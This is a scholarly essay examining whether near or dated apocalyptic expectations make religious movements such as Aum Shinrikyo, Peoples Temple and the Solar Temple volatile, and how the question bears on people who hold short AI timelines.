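# Imminence, dated deadlines and short AI timelines as a source of volatility

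## What imminence, deadlines and volatility mean

Many religious movements, and some political ones, have taught that the present world will soon end or change beyond recognition. A few of them have ended in mass suicide, murder or armed conflict with the state, and scholars and security agencies disagree about why. One possible explanation is that people who think the end is near, especially if they have a date for it, may see less reason to act as though ordinary life will go on. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), for instance, attributes an "inherent volatility" to the world view that some of these movements build from their doctrines. Other researchers emphasize failing leaders, internal trouble or outside pressure. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some forecasters expect AI to transform the world by 2027 or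 2030.

### Apocalypse, millennium, volatility

"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for disclosure, which opens the book of Revelation. CenSAMM's dictionary entry *Apocalypticism* (2021) describes how the word gradually came to mean a great cataclysm, whether or not God is involved. The entry's working definition covers belief in the impending or possible destruction of the world, and belief in the destruction or radical transformation of the existing social order. An apocalyptic group is one whose members organise their life together around the belief that such an end or transformation will come soon.

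The historian Norman Cohn defined millennialism as the hope of a salvation that is collective, earthly, imminent, total and brought about by supernatural agents. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, drops three of these conditions because some groups hope for heaven, for something short of perfection, or for help from beings they do not regard as supernatural. She keeps "imminent", but her article includes a counter-example. Members of the Rectified Confucian Way, a Korean movement, believe that the perfect age began in 1988 and will unfold gradually, through etiquette camps for children and family rituals.

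Millennialism here means the belief that a collective salvation or perfected age is coming, often after a catastrophe. If the definition also required that age to be near, we couldn't ask what nearness adds to the belief. Imminence is therefore defined separately, as the sense that the end is close enough to govern what one does now, with or without a date.

"Volatility" is the vaguest of these words. In *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, Walliss writes of "volatility or even violence" in apocalyptic groups, which suggests that he considers volatility the broader term. It is best understood as a readiness to change conduct abruptly and drastically. It includes attacks on outsiders, suicide, ruinous sacrifice, splits and sudden mass exit.

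Such groups rarely attack strangers, and a count of only those attacks would miss most of the deaths. Eileen Barker, a sociologist of religion, said on the Religious Studies Project panel *Millennialism and Violence?* (2017) that nearly all the violence they commit falls on their own members. The best-known cases support this. In 1978 members of Peoples Temple, an American movement that had settled at Jonestown in Guyana, shot dead five people in and around a visiting congressman's party. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger 1998) counts 913 people who then died in the settlement itself. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, a Californian group that expected a spacecraft to collect them, killed themselves in 1997 and attacked nobody. The largest toll was among Russian Old Believers in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. *Religious Mass Suicide Before Jonestown*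 (Robbins 1986) reports that tens of thousands of them took their own lives, mostly by fire, amid general apocalyptic excitement. The main exception is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese movement whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing twelve people and injuring more than 5,000.

Some abrupt changes harm nobody, and a study limited to violence would miss them. From 1909, leading Theosophists, members of an international occult society, prepared an Indian boy named Jiddu Krishnamurti to become the vehicle of a coming World Teacher, and believers joined an Order of the Star to await him. Krishnamurti dissolved the order in 1929, without violence.

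### Four things that usually run together

The statement that a group "thinks the world is about to end" covers several separate things: how near its members think the end is, how precisely they date it, how certain they are, and what they think its nearness requires of them.

How soon an end is expected and how precisely it is dated are separate matters. The opening verses of Revelation say that "the time is near" but name no year. In 1987 Shoko Asahara, Aum's leader, said that a nuclear war would break out some time between 1999 and 2003. That is a dated prediction, a claim that the end will come on a named day, in a named year or by a named deadline, but the war was still at least twelve years away. Asahara also set a much closer deadline, teaching that believers could avert the war if Aum opened a centre in every country and trained 30,000 renunciants (members who gave up the world for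 full-time practice) by 1993. A deadline for action can thus put pressure on people long before the predicted end. Walliss reports that by 1990 Aum had recruited less than two per cent of the number it needed.

Certainty also varies, and outsiders find it hard to judge. Ryuho Okawa, who led Aum's rival Kofuku no Kagaku, prophesied that a third world war would start in 1999 and that most of the world's population would be lost. Ian Reader reports in *Millennialism with and without the violence* (2014) that when he asked the movement's officials about these prophecies, they said it had never considered catastrophe inevitable and had raised the possibility to wake people up. Their account may be unreliable, since they gave it many years after the prediction failed. Still, Reader also finds much optimism in the movement's earlier teaching, including a promise that Japan would survive and lead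 the world, and he thinks the alarming prophecies may have been partly a way to attract members.

Believers' conduct depends most directly on what they think the nearness of the end requires of them. Many wait. Barker notes that most such believers expect God, or some other power, to do the work. Others prepare. The Order of the Solar Temple, an esoteric group active in Switzerland, France and Quebec, founded "survival farms" in Canada in the 1980s to ride out an ecological collapse. Kofuku no Kagaku issued warnings. Still other groups try to prevent the catastrophe, usually by gentle means, a pattern that scholars call avertive apocalypticism. Members of the American Church Universal and Triumphant chanted invocations, and a Catholic group known as the Baysiders prayed the rosary. But prevention can also be murderous. Wessinger classes the Nazi genocide as avertive apocalypticism because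 its perpetrators believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. Some believers attack because they think the last battle has begun and they are soldiers in it.

A doctrine can become lethal without a new date, because what followers must do can change while the end they expect stays much the same. After a Canadian court convicted one of the Solar Temple's leaders over an illegal attempt to buy a gun, the group's teaching shifted from surviving the collapse to leaving the physical world before it came. Fifty-three people connected with the group died in October 1994, some by suicide and some by murder.

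Aum is harder to interpret because the predicted date of the war, the group's certainty about it and the members' task all changed. In 1987 the group expected the war to be at least twelve years away, believed its members could avert it, and gave them the task of recruiting and meditating. By January 1995 Asahara was saying that the war would begin that year, the leadership regarded it as inevitable, and members had made chemical weapons. Judging from these two points alone, any of the three changes could be to blame for the violence, but the order of events helps a little. Walliss says the secret work on weapons began in the aftermath of a humiliating election defeat in 1990, and Reader dates the declarations of an inevitable war from 1993 onwards. The arming began before Asahara moved the war forward to 1995, so the new date cannot have started it, though it may have hurried the attack.

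### The approach, the day and the aftermath

A date could affect conduct at three moments, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

As a predicted date approaches, people plan less far ahead. Someone who expects the world to end in three years has little reason to save for old age, and may give away a house or leave a job. Such choices are hard to undo, and each one leaves the person worse off if the prediction is wrong. If the date makes people volatile at this stage, signs such as gifts, resignations, broken family ties and a rush to recruit should appear before the prediction has failed.

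A set date brings believers together at one time, in a state of high expectation, and can give them the occasion for an act they already have in mind. On 22 March 1997, when the comet Hale-Bopp came closest to the earth, the members of Heaven's Gate began their suicides near San Diego and five members of the Solar Temple killed themselves in Quebec. Sixteen others from the Solar Temple had died near Grenoble around the winter solstice of 1995. In these cases believers used the calendar or the sky to decide when to act, rather than waiting to see whether a prediction would come true.

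The aftermath begins with disconfirmation, when a predicted date passes without the predicted event. Believers may then leave, recalculate, reinterpret what happened or turn on the person who told them to expect it. The Ugandan Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God went through a series of failed prophecies in the 1990s. Members defected, and some demanded their donations back; about 780 people died in murders and suicides in the spring of 2000. Most research on failed prophecy concerns the aftermath, and Dawson (1999) complains that it mixes two questions, whether disappointed groups seek converts and whether they survive. Neither is quite a question about volatility, since a group may survive by calming down or by splitting in two.

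Believers who expect the end very soon but name no date remain in constant expectation, because no particular day can prove them wrong. They are therefore unlikely to suffer whatever harm comes from disappointment, but the harm from urgency may last as long as they hold the belief.

### How groups adjust nearness

How near a doctrine's goal seems is not fixed. Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religion, coined the phrase "managed millennialism" for an expectation that believers hold at a workable distance. In the passage that Wessinger quotes, the goal will arrive "soon enough that individual members' efforts make a difference", but not so soon as to upset daily life or social duties. The same chapter by Stone, in a passage reprinted as *A Millennial Vision of World Peace Founded on Nichiren's Teachings*, describes two large Japanese lay Buddhist organisations, Soka Gakkai and Rissho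 Kosei-kai. Their members pursue world peace, a hope that can last for generations, through personal religious practice and by working within existing institutions.

Wessinger finds that persecution tends to make believers expect catastrophe more strongly and sooner, while accommodation with the surrounding society lets them put it off to a distant, unspecified future. For example, David Koresh, who led a Seventh-day Adventist offshoot called the Branch Davidians at Waco, Texas, had taught that worldly powers would attack the faithful in the last days. In 1993 federal agents raided the community and then surrounded it for 51 days. On Wessinger's reading, every hostile move confirmed Koresh's prophecies to his followers.

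Success can lead a movement away from talk of destruction, even when its prophecy comes true. Sayo Kitamura, who founded a new religion in Japan towards the end of the Second World War, foretold the country's defeat and the destruction of its order in flames. After the defeat, her standing rose and the new regime let her preach freely. Reader describes how the movement then turned to building a religious centre as the symbol of its new world.

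These are generalisations from case histories, and Wessinger's early comparisons drew chiefly on groups that had ended in deaths or armed standoffs. The peaceful Japanese movements Reader studied are a useful check, and they support the same conclusions. The pattern makes it harder to blame imminence for violence. A siege may lead a group both to expect the end sooner and to fight, in which case imminence and violence would rise together even if neither caused the other.

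### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, ideally given as a spread of probabilities over years. The level is often "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters also use the near-synonyms AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence, and define them differently, so two people who name the same year may have different events in mind. An unqualified "by 2027" is a dated prediction, which will be either right or wrong when the year ends. "A 50% chance by 2030" leaves an equal chance that the event comes later, perhaps decades later, or never. Suppose the same forecaster also gives 70% by 2035. If 2030 ends without the event, the 50 percentage points she gave to the years up to then no longer count. Of the remaining 50, 20 fall in the next five years, so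 her chance of seeing the event by 2035 is now 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. She had given even odds to the event not happening by 2030, so she revises her estimate and carries on. "Possibly very soon" gives neither a year nor a probability. The speaker might mean 5% or 50%, and no passing year can refute the claim, yet a listener may find it as urgent as either of the others.

### The question

Apocalyptic doctrine alone cannot explain why some religious movements turn violent. Thomas Robbins, in *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements* (2009), judges that an apocalyptic outlook may be necessary for the most spectacular cases but is not sufficient, since many peaceful movements share it. Imminence or a date might be part of the difference. A group that expects the end within a few years, or on a known day, might be readier for drastic action than a group with the same doctrine, equally trusted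 leaders and the same enemies but no such expectation. If so, we also need to ask whether the effect carries over to people whose expectation about AI is a probability, which they can revise when a year goes by.

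## The view that a near date makes a group more volatile

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service dated its paper on doomsday movements 18 December 1999, two weeks before the new year that had prompted it. The paper addressed which groups might turn violent and how an officer could tell that one was about to. The FBI had released its own assessment, Project Megiddo, a little earlier. Riedl recounts in *Apocalyptic Politics* that the Bureau expected more terrorism with apocalyptic motives in 2000.

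Their answer is a one-page checklist that sorts the characteristics of a dangerous group under apocalyptic beliefs, charismatic leadership and actions by authorities. Imminence is one of the five beliefs listed, along with dualism (the world divided into camps of good and evil), the conviction of being a persecuted elect, determinism, and the idea that salvation comes through fighting. The entries on leadership concern the leader's control over members, the lack of restraints on him, and the group's withdrawal from society. Those on authorities include hasty police action and a "spiral of amplification", in which each official sanction strengthens the group's beliefs and leads to conduct that brings heavier sanctions.

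The argument about imminence is that members who believe the last days are unfolding in front of them feel pressure "to take immediate action to ensure their salvation". That action could be peaceful, such as prayer, so the danger comes from combining imminence with other items on the list. A group that is sure it will win the final battle, and thinks the battle has begun, may feel it has no choice but to set off the catastrophe itself.

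The Canadian Security Intelligence Service also mentions dates in its early warning signs, where a prophecy that fails "by a set date" is an example of humiliation, alongside the arrest of leaders on minor charges. On this account, a date can do harm by putting pressure on a group as it approaches, and also by shaming the group if it passes and the prophecy has failed.

The checklist is weak evidence. It is based on a review of published literature, illustrated with notorious cases, so it cannot show how many peaceful groups have the same characteristics. It cites an estimate that about 400 groups worldwide expected catastrophe on or around the year 2000, and an officer looking for imminence alone would have had to watch them all. Its one extended example, the Order of the Solar Temple, also points to causes other than a date. The events it lists before the deaths of 1994 are police investigations,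 near bankruptcy, bad publicity, a change of leadership and a leader's failing health. This material could support little more than Robbins's judgement that an apocalyptic outlook is not enough by itself.

### How a near end might change what people do

The medieval historian Richard Landes distinguishes normal time from "apocalyptic time", in which people eagerly await a great upheaval that they think is upon them. According to a Religion Dispatches review of his book *Heaven on Earth*, believers in apocalyptic time see signs and symbols everywhere, a state Landes calls semiotic arousal. In Frontline's online roundtable *apocalypse!*, he says they are also "vocationally aroused", meaning they feel that their whole lives have prepared them for the task in front of them.

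People in that state are not necessarily violent. Landes's own example of the effect of a date is the Peace of God, a movement of mass assemblies for peace in France as the year 1000 approached. When neither the Last Judgment nor the kingdom of Christ arrived, people moved the date to 1033 and held a second wave of peace assemblies. The argument needs further steps to get from excitement to recklessness.

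One step in the argument is that a near end shrinks future penalties. Suppose a crime carries ten years in prison. Someone certain that the world will end in two years expects to serve only two of them, and debts or a ruined career shrink in the same way. Doubt restores much of the deterrent. If that person sees an even chance of the world ending in two years, and otherwise expects to serve the full term, the expected sentence is six years (half of two plus half of ten). *The Apocalyptic Imagination Paranoia, History, and Violence*, published by TORCH, a humanities centre at Oxford, describes a moral version of this effect, in which believers for whom time is always running out escape from history, and with it from responsibility for the world.

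Some deterrents grow stronger as the end comes nearer. A Christian who thinks murder is a sin and expects God to judge her next year has a more pressing reason not to kill than her neighbours do. Expecting judgment soon removes restraint only from people who think God permits or commands the act.

Irreversible sacrifices may also make believers less willing to give up a prophecy. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a fifteen-year-old Xhosa girl in southern Africa, prophesied that the British would leave and plenty would return if her people slaughtered their cattle, stopped planting and destroyed their stores of grain. Very many Xhosa obeyed. Each household that obeyed would have less to live on if she was wrong, which gave it a stronger motive to keep believing her. But British encroachment had already put Xhosa society under great strain, and people with less to fear from the British might have ignored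 her.

Expectation also affects how people read the news. In Frontline's *signs of the end time*, Paul Boyer, a historian of American prophecy belief, lists events that believers take as signals, including wars, growing wickedness, environmental hazards and the emergence of a global economy. Because there is nearly always a war somewhere, a group that looks for confirmation in such events will soon find it, and each new sign makes the end seem closer.

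In *The Metronome of Apocalyptic Time* (2015), the extremism researcher J.M. Berger argues that social media speed this up, using the case of Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that had declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria the year before. Braiterman (2015) quotes Berger's three mechanisms in *(ISIS) Accelerating Apocalyptic Techno-Time Online*. The first, "temporal compression", is the belief that the foretold events are imminent or under way and that time is running out, which a rapid stream of posts encourages more than older media could. The second is social contagion, in which long and intense contact online spreads the belief to people far away. The third is immersion, in which the volume of material gradually replaces a supporter's ordinary experience with another version of reality.

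Berger's mechanisms plausibly explain how urgency could spread without anyone naming a date. But they cover only how a belief spreads, not whether the people who adopted it became readier to act. Islamic State also offered its supporters a territory to move to and a war to fight in, so the effect of urgency is hard to isolate.

The last step in the argument is that waiting comes to seem wrong. *Roosters Crow, Owls Hoot* (Landes, McGhee and O'Leary, 2005) describes millennialists as people who see the injustices that others ignore as the central issue. To someone who holds that view and thinks the decisive moment has come, caution can look like complicity. Thomas Müntzer, a radical preacher of the German Reformation who died in 1525, drew that conclusion explicitly. In the book of Daniel, a stone "cut from a mountain by no human hand" smashes an idol that represents the empires of the world.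 Müntzer warned his hearers that this did not excuse them from acting. Riedl explains that he taught that God's people had to carry out God's plan themselves, and that the stone would crush anyone who failed to join in.

### Slow work and a short horizon

The most persuasive argument for this view is that a deadline makes patient methods look useless. Suppose a lawful campaign has a 5% chance of success each year, regardless of earlier results. The chance that it fails every year for n years is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that it succeeds within n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% over 20 years but only 10% over two.

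Suppose that an impatient member proposes seizing a public building instead, and that everyone agrees this has a 25% chance of achieving the group's aim. If the group has 20 years, the campaign is much more likely to succeed. If it has two, the seizure is two and a half times as likely to succeed. The change comes between five years, when the campaign's chance is 23%, and six, when it is 26%. The members' aim and their beliefs about both methods are the same in each case, so the difference is due only to the time available.

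The weak point is the 25% chance given to the seizure. If the true chance is 5%, the lawful campaign is better over any period of two years or more. Drastic action may also damage the lawful campaign. If a failed seizure led to arrests and public disgust that cut the campaign's yearly chance from 5% to 1%, the group's overall chance of success within two years would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.99²), or about 7%, compared with 10% without the seizure. Over 20 years, its chance would fall from 64% to 22%.

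At 25%, the seizure would still be the better option over two years, even counting the damage. The decision therefore depends on an estimate of how well drastic action works, and people who think they have no time left are unlikely to check that estimate carefully.

A short horizon also leaves no time to repair a mistake. If a blunder halts the campaign for two years, a group that has 20 years still has 18, and its chance of success drops only from 64% to 60%. A group that has two years has no time left. If the deadline turns out to be wrong, members must live with the damage for years that they left out of the calculation.

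### Rebels in a hurry

*Fear and Trembling* (Rapoport, 1984) allows a rough comparison between impatient and patient believers. It studies early religious groups that used terror, including the Assassins, a medieval Shia sect that gave up terror in the thirteenth century, and the Zealots and Sicarii, Jewish rebels against Rome in the first century. All three groups killed people and drew inspiration from messianic hopes.

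The Assassins and the Jewish rebels killed for different purposes and at a different pace. The Assassins' murders protected the missionaries who were slowly converting the population, and Rapoport thinks they acted as though they expected to absorb the Muslim world piece by piece. The Jewish rebels wanted a mass uprising at once. Sicarii mingled with festival crowds in Jerusalem and stabbed prominent Jews they thought too close to Greek and Roman ways. On the sabbath, rebels massacred a Roman garrison that had laid down its arms under a promise of safe passage. Later they murdered Roman peace envoys. These acts each made a settlement harder to reach and discredited the people on both sides who wanted one.

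Rapoport attributes the haste largely to doctrine. Jewish prophecies described a series of catastrophes just before the messiah came, and for a generation before the revolt people had been looking for signs of them in current events. God would decide the date, but many believers thought that people could bring it forward by prayer, repentance or martyrdom. If those methods fail and believers also think that terrible suffering must come before paradise, Rapoport expects that sooner or later they will try to "force history" by causing the suffering themselves.

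Rapoport uses the same reasoning to explain why Zealot leaders burned their own side's food supply during the long siege of Jerusalem, which seems to make no military sense. He suggests that they meant to prove to God that they relied on him alone, so that he would have to keep his promise to rescue the righteous. This is an inference about motive, and Josephus, the main source for the revolt, was a Jewish commander who had gone over to the Romans. Still, the explanation closely fits the argument about irreversible sacrifice.

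Rapoport's comparison concerns imminence without a date, since the rebels were watching for signs and had no particular year in mind. It also suggests that urgency affects the pace and reach of violence more than whether it occurs, because the patient Assassins were murderers too. Urgency was not the only difference between the rebels and the Assassins. Several rebel organisations competed in Judea, and each had reason to commit worse atrocities than its rivals to prove its commitment. Rome was so anxious to avoid a war that it held back, which Rapoport thinks encouraged recklessness.

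Riedl contradicts him on the role of apocalyptic belief in such revolts. Riedl holds that apocalyptically minded Jews and Christians stayed out of the risings against the empires because they expected God to do the fighting. He finds no apocalyptic writer calling on readers to use violence until about 1420, when the Taborites, a radical movement in Bohemia, expected to destroy evil at Christ's side. Riedl works mainly from texts, and the men who carried daggers in Jerusalem may not have shared the writers' restraint. Still, his survey covers well over a thousand years in which writers described a bloody end of the world and told their readers to leave the violence to God.

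### Aum Shinrikyo

People who fear the effect of deadlines on a group cite Aum Shinrikyo most readily. The group predicted a war, set a numerical target with a date, and eventually carried out an attack with a chemical weapon. The record is detailed enough to show the order of events.

Asahara's message was still fairly hopeful in 1987, when he first predicted a nuclear war. Walliss explains that Asahara blamed the coming destruction on the bad karma of materialism and believed that spiritual effort could prevent it. Aum's mission was to build Shambhala, a Buddhist paradise on earth, starting in Japan. From 1988 the group set up self-sufficient "Lotus Villages", where members could give up their attachments to the outside world.

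Aum grew quickly between 1986 and 1988, from three renunciants to 113 and from 35 lay members to around 4,000. Without a target, Asahara could have called this a success. But to reach the 30,000 renunciants it needed by 1993 to avert the war, Aum had to triple their number every year. In 1990 it still had fewer than 600, and it would have had to multiply them more than fiftyfold in three years. As in the arithmetic above, slow persuasion could no longer meet the deadline.

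Aum had other troubles at the same time. In February 1989 members killed a follower, Shuji Taguchi, who wanted to leave and knew about an earlier death that the leaders had concealed. In April the authorities rejected Aum's application to register as a religious corporation, after former members and the families of renunciants complained that Aum was cutting people off from their parents. Aum was registered later that year, but the press and an association of aggrieved families kept pressuring it. In November members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families, along with his wife and baby son.

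Asahara had meanwhile founded a political party to warn the public of the catastrophe and advance the Shambhala project. He predicted that the party would win the general election of February 1990 and that he would top the ballot himself. His followers campaigned outside railway stations, wearing papier-mâché heads of him and singing a song made up mostly of his name. He received 1,783 of the roughly 500,000 votes cast in his district. All the party's other candidates also lost heavily, and the press ridiculed them.

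After the defeat, Asahara announced that Aum would stop trying to save the world and would save only its own members. The group secretly began to develop chemical and biological weapons. By 1993 Asahara was saying that war was inevitable. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute involving Aum. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway.

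Aum's turn to violence can be read as a response to a deadline. The group set itself a task with a date, fell hopelessly behind, concluded that it could not prevent the war and prepared to fight in it. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service makes the stronger claim that members hoped to start a world war and so fulfil their prophecy. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, whom Riedl quotes, called the attack part of a "self-assigned project of making Armageddon happen".

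Walliss thinks humiliation made the group volatile. In his reading, the slow recruitment, the refused registration and above all the election defeat undermined Asahara's image as a man with supernatural powers, and Asahara took the election result as the public's scornful rejection of his offer of salvation. Walliss treats this as an example of a crisis of charismatic authority, a more general danger that arises when followers have reason to stop believing in a leader's special gifts.

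The order of events favours Walliss's account over the simplest version of the deadline explanation. When the weapons work began, the recruiting deadline was still three years away and the predicted war at least nine. Aum's rival Kofuku no Kagaku, whose leader had also predicted a world war in 1999, did not arm itself. The immediate reason for the subway attack had little to do with either date. Asahara expected a police raid within days, and the court that sentenced him to death found that he had ordered the attack to disrupt it.

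Walliss's explanation still leaves a role for dates, because Asahara brought some of his humiliations on himself by attaching numbers and dates to his promises, which gave him more ways to fail publicly. Growing from three renunciants to 113 was a failure only because he had set a target of 30,000, and losing an election was worse because he had prophesied that he would win. Landes makes a related point in a roundtable published by Frontline, where he says that it is easy to be patient while things are going well and that the temptation to turn to coercion comes when events stop confirming the prophecy. On this view, impatience and humiliation are parts of the same process, and Aum's history gives no way to measure how much each contributed.

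Neither explanation accounts for all of Aum's violence. Aum killed Taguchi to keep a secret, before the refused registration and before the election. By the time of the election, Asahara's worst public defeat, Aum had murdered at least four people.

### The first day of the year 1400

Unlike any of Aum's acts of violence, the seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca, the holiest site in Islam, fell on a prophesied date. Several hundred armed men took the mosque at dawn on 20 November 1979, the first day of the year 1400 in the Islamic calendar. Their leader, Juhayman al-Utaybi, had served in the Saudi National Guard. He presented his brother-in-law, Muhammad al-Qahtani, to the worshippers as the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. The rebels relied on traditions that the Mahdi will be proclaimed beside the Kaaba, the shrine at the centre of the mosque, and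 that the earth will swallow an army that marches against him. Saudi forces took two weeks to recapture the building. Al-Qahtani died in the fighting, along with more than 200 other people, and the government later beheaded 63 of the captured rebels.

In the JCFA interview *Jihad, Apocalypse, and Anti-Semitism*, Landes describes a Muslim tradition that a "renewer" of the faith will appear every hundred years. He regards the title as a coded name for a messianic figure, one that lets people say the man revitalised religion even if he turns out not to be the messiah. In his essay *on the dangers of ignoring apocalyptic icebergs y1k and y2k*, Landes argues that a "big date" in any calendar can act as a trigger, making people who already hold a millennial belief expect its fulfilment now.

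Juhayman's case is better evidence for the power of a date than anything in Aum's history. His followers needed a redeemer and a time to reveal him, and they found the time in the turn of the century. But they had other reasons to fight. They regarded the Saudi monarchy as corrupt and illegitimate, the police had already arrested a number of them, and Juhayman had been in hiding for well over a year. Several members had dreamed that al-Qahtani was the Mahdi, and these dreams did at least as much as the date to persuade the rest. The new century may therefore explain only the timing of their attack.

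Landes connects other upheavals with the turn of an Islamic century, but the evidence for these is weaker. He links the year 1400 with the revolution that brought Ayatollah Khomeini to power in Iran, but Khomeini won in February 1979, nine months before that year began. He links the year 1300 with the Sudanese leader who fought the British as the Mahdi, but the leader proclaimed himself the Mahdi in 1881, more than a year before 1300 began. Anyone who accepts events from a year or two on either side of a round number will find some that fit. The tradition of the renewer was centuries old, and Muslims everywhere entered the year 1400 within a day or so of one another, yet only a few hundred took up arms in Mecca.

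## The view that other pressures do the work

So few of the people who expect a catastrophe by the same date turn violent that several scholars of religion look for the causes elsewhere, in a group's progress toward its goal, its leader's standing or its relations with outsiders. They mostly accept that a catastrophic outlook contributes, but they disagree about which of these pressures leads people with that outlook to kill, and about how much a date adds to the risk.

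### A goal in danger

Wessinger starts from a group's "ultimate concern", the goal that matters most to its members. Many people would give up such a goal to save their lives, but some will kill or die for it. She expects violence when members of a catastrophic group believe both that outsiders are persecuting them and that they are failing to reach the goal. Violence then seems to them a way to save the goal. She calls a group in this position a fragile millennial group.

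Peoples Temple fits the description closely. Its members wanted to build a commune free of racism and class as a model for a future society. By 1978 the settlement was struggling economically, important members had defected, and its leader, Jim Jones, had become addicted to drugs. Then Congressman Leo Ryan arrived with reporters and worried relatives, and some residents decided to leave with him. Because the community's goal was to stay together, each departure was a defeat. By the group's own reasoning, dying together would prevent anyone from breaking them up further.

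In this theory, feeling persecuted is not enough to make a group fragile. In Wessinger's reading of the siege at Waco, the Branch Davidians never doubted that they would reach their goal, and they spent part of the time trying to convert the FBI's negotiators. She classes them as an "assaulted" group, as distinct from fragile groups, which start the violence themselves.

Wessinger treats a date mainly as a symptom. When a group brings its predicted end forward, she calls the change a "barometer" of how persecuted its members feel. The change can warn of trouble, but it doesn't cause it. She lists thirteen characteristics that would worry her in any catastrophic group, including belief in conspiracies, dependence on one leader and a high personal cost of leaving. A date is not among them, and the nearness of the end counts only as part of the catastrophic outlook. The closest entry is a leader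 who sets impossible goals. A dated prediction can be such a goal, especially if followers think the leader infallible, as Aum's did. On this theory, a date can increase the strain on a group that is already fragile.

### A leader in trouble

Walliss accepts this account of Peoples Temple, Aum and the Solar Temple, but argues that outside opposition is neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. He thinks it is not necessary because Heaven's Gate and the Ugandan movement seem to have destroyed themselves through internal troubles alone, though he cannot rule out some outside influence. It is easier to show that opposition is not sufficient. In 1996 FBI agents surrounded the Montana Freemen, an armed group that wanted to overthrow the federal government, for 81 days, and nobody died. But Wessinger credits the agents' patience, so the way outsiders oppose a group may also matter.

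Walliss identifies a crisis of charismatic authority as the recurring factor. He follows the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that leaders have charisma only while their followers credit them with extraordinary powers. Such leaders must keep proving their powers, whereas an ordinary official stays in office after a bad year. Weber's example of such a leader was the Chinese emperor, who might have to do public penance or even abdicate after a flood or a lost war.

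Walliss describes three kinds of crisis. A leader may suffer a public rebuff, as Asahara did in the 1990 election. Someone may expose the leader's tricks. Sakamoto, the lawyer whom Aum members murdered, had found that the laboratory tests that supposedly proved Asahara's blood was unique had never taken place. Or the leader's health may fail. Residents of Jonestown heard Jones slur his words over the loudspeakers and saw him stagger around the settlement. Marshall Applewhite, the leader of Heaven's Gate, wrongly believed that he was dying of cancer. He had taught his followers that only he could guide them to the "Next Level", so if he died first they might be stranded on earth. One of them wrote that once he was gone there would be "no reason to stay a moment longer".

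Heaven's Gate thus had a deadline that did not depend on any prophecy. Its members expected the earth to be destroyed soon, but they also had to act before their sick leader died, which they expected to happen soon. The earlier argument that a short horizon makes patience look useless applies to both events.

The weakness of Walliss's explanation is that such troubles are common. Leaders of peaceful groups also grow old, fall ill and lose face, but he does not count those cases. He acknowledges that most crises of authority pass without lasting damage, and he thinks such crises were enough by themselves only in Heaven's Gate and Uganda.

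Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, explains why these crises are hard to manage. A charismatic leader must maintain a superhuman image while preventing followers from identifying with him too closely. He must also pass some authority to offices and rules, and keep producing new successes. Leaders who handle these tasks badly make a group unstable, and its members become desperate. Dawson considers apocalyptic belief, intense devotion to a leader and isolation from society all necessary for the major incidents, but he does not think the three together guarantee violence.

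In Dawson's account, nearness matters because human laws lose their force for people who expect God's law to replace them soon. Nearness would then intensify other strains, whether or not anyone had set a date. Walliss treats a date as a possible trigger, because a prophet who names a day can fail in public. He thinks leaders are relatively rarely exposed this way, since they usually manage to explain the failure away.

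### Opponents outside

Other sociologists put more weight on a group's opponents. Hall, Schuyler and Trinh argue that violence can arise from how a society responds to a movement, as well as from the movement's beliefs or its leader's personality. This is essentially the "spiral of amplification" on the Canadian checklist, with former members and reporters adding to the pressure from officials. Bromley calls the end point of such a spiral a "dramatic denouement", in which one or both sides decide that the other is destroying the conditions for their existence and that they cannot tolerate it.

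Walliss reads these writers as blaming outside opposition "largely, if not exclusively". Bromley's definition is weaker than that, because it allows the movement to be the side that decides to act. Mayer (2002) also reports that Bromley urged researchers to move from theories of provocation to theories of interaction. So evidence that a group had serious internal troubles does not refute Bromley. A group that killed without any real conflict with outsiders would be a clearer counter-example, and Heaven's Gate comes close.

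Waco is the best case for this view. Federal agents raided the Branch Davidians' home on 28 February 1993, although their leader, David Koresh, had a record of cooperating with investigators. The siege ended on 19 April, when the building burned down during an FBI assault with tanks and tear gas, and 74 people inside died. *The spirituality of apocalyptic and millenarian groups* (de Villiers, 2018) finds that the authorities made little attempt to understand the group's religion and showed contempt for it in the negotiations.

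Predicted dates explain much less of the violence at Waco. Florence Houteff, who led the group from which the Branch Davidians had split, predicted that the end would come on 22 April 1959. Large crowds gathered, nothing happened, and most of her followers left for good. Koresh expected to fight in Israel in 1995, but the killing started in 1993, on the day armed agents arrived.

If opposition is the main cause, a date need not affect the members. It may still affect their opponents, because police and reporters know when to turn up.

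### The Order of the Solar Temple

The Solar Temple expected a catastrophe for years without setting a date. Joseph Di Mambro, a French former jeweller who claimed to speak for hidden spiritual masters, ran the order from behind the scenes. Luc Jouret, a homeopathic doctor, attracted recruits through public lectures. He taught that pollution had made the earth sick, and that a chosen few would survive an ecological collapse and begin a new age. In 1986 the order published two books on survival beyond the year 2000. Members expected to live through the disaster and built farms to use afterward. They chose Canada for the farms because they thought a granite plate with a strong magnetic field would protect the area around Toronto.

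The order had 442 members in January 1989, but its commune in Quebec had already voted Jouret out as head in 1987. In 1990 Di Mambro's son Elie discovered how his father staged the apparitions at the order's rituals. King Arthur's sword, which seemed to float, was a painted prop under black light, and one of the visiting masters was Di Mambro's wife in disguise. Antonio Dutoit, who engineered the effects, confirmed the trick and later left. Some members excused it as a way to keep weaker souls in the order, but many others resigned and demanded their money back.

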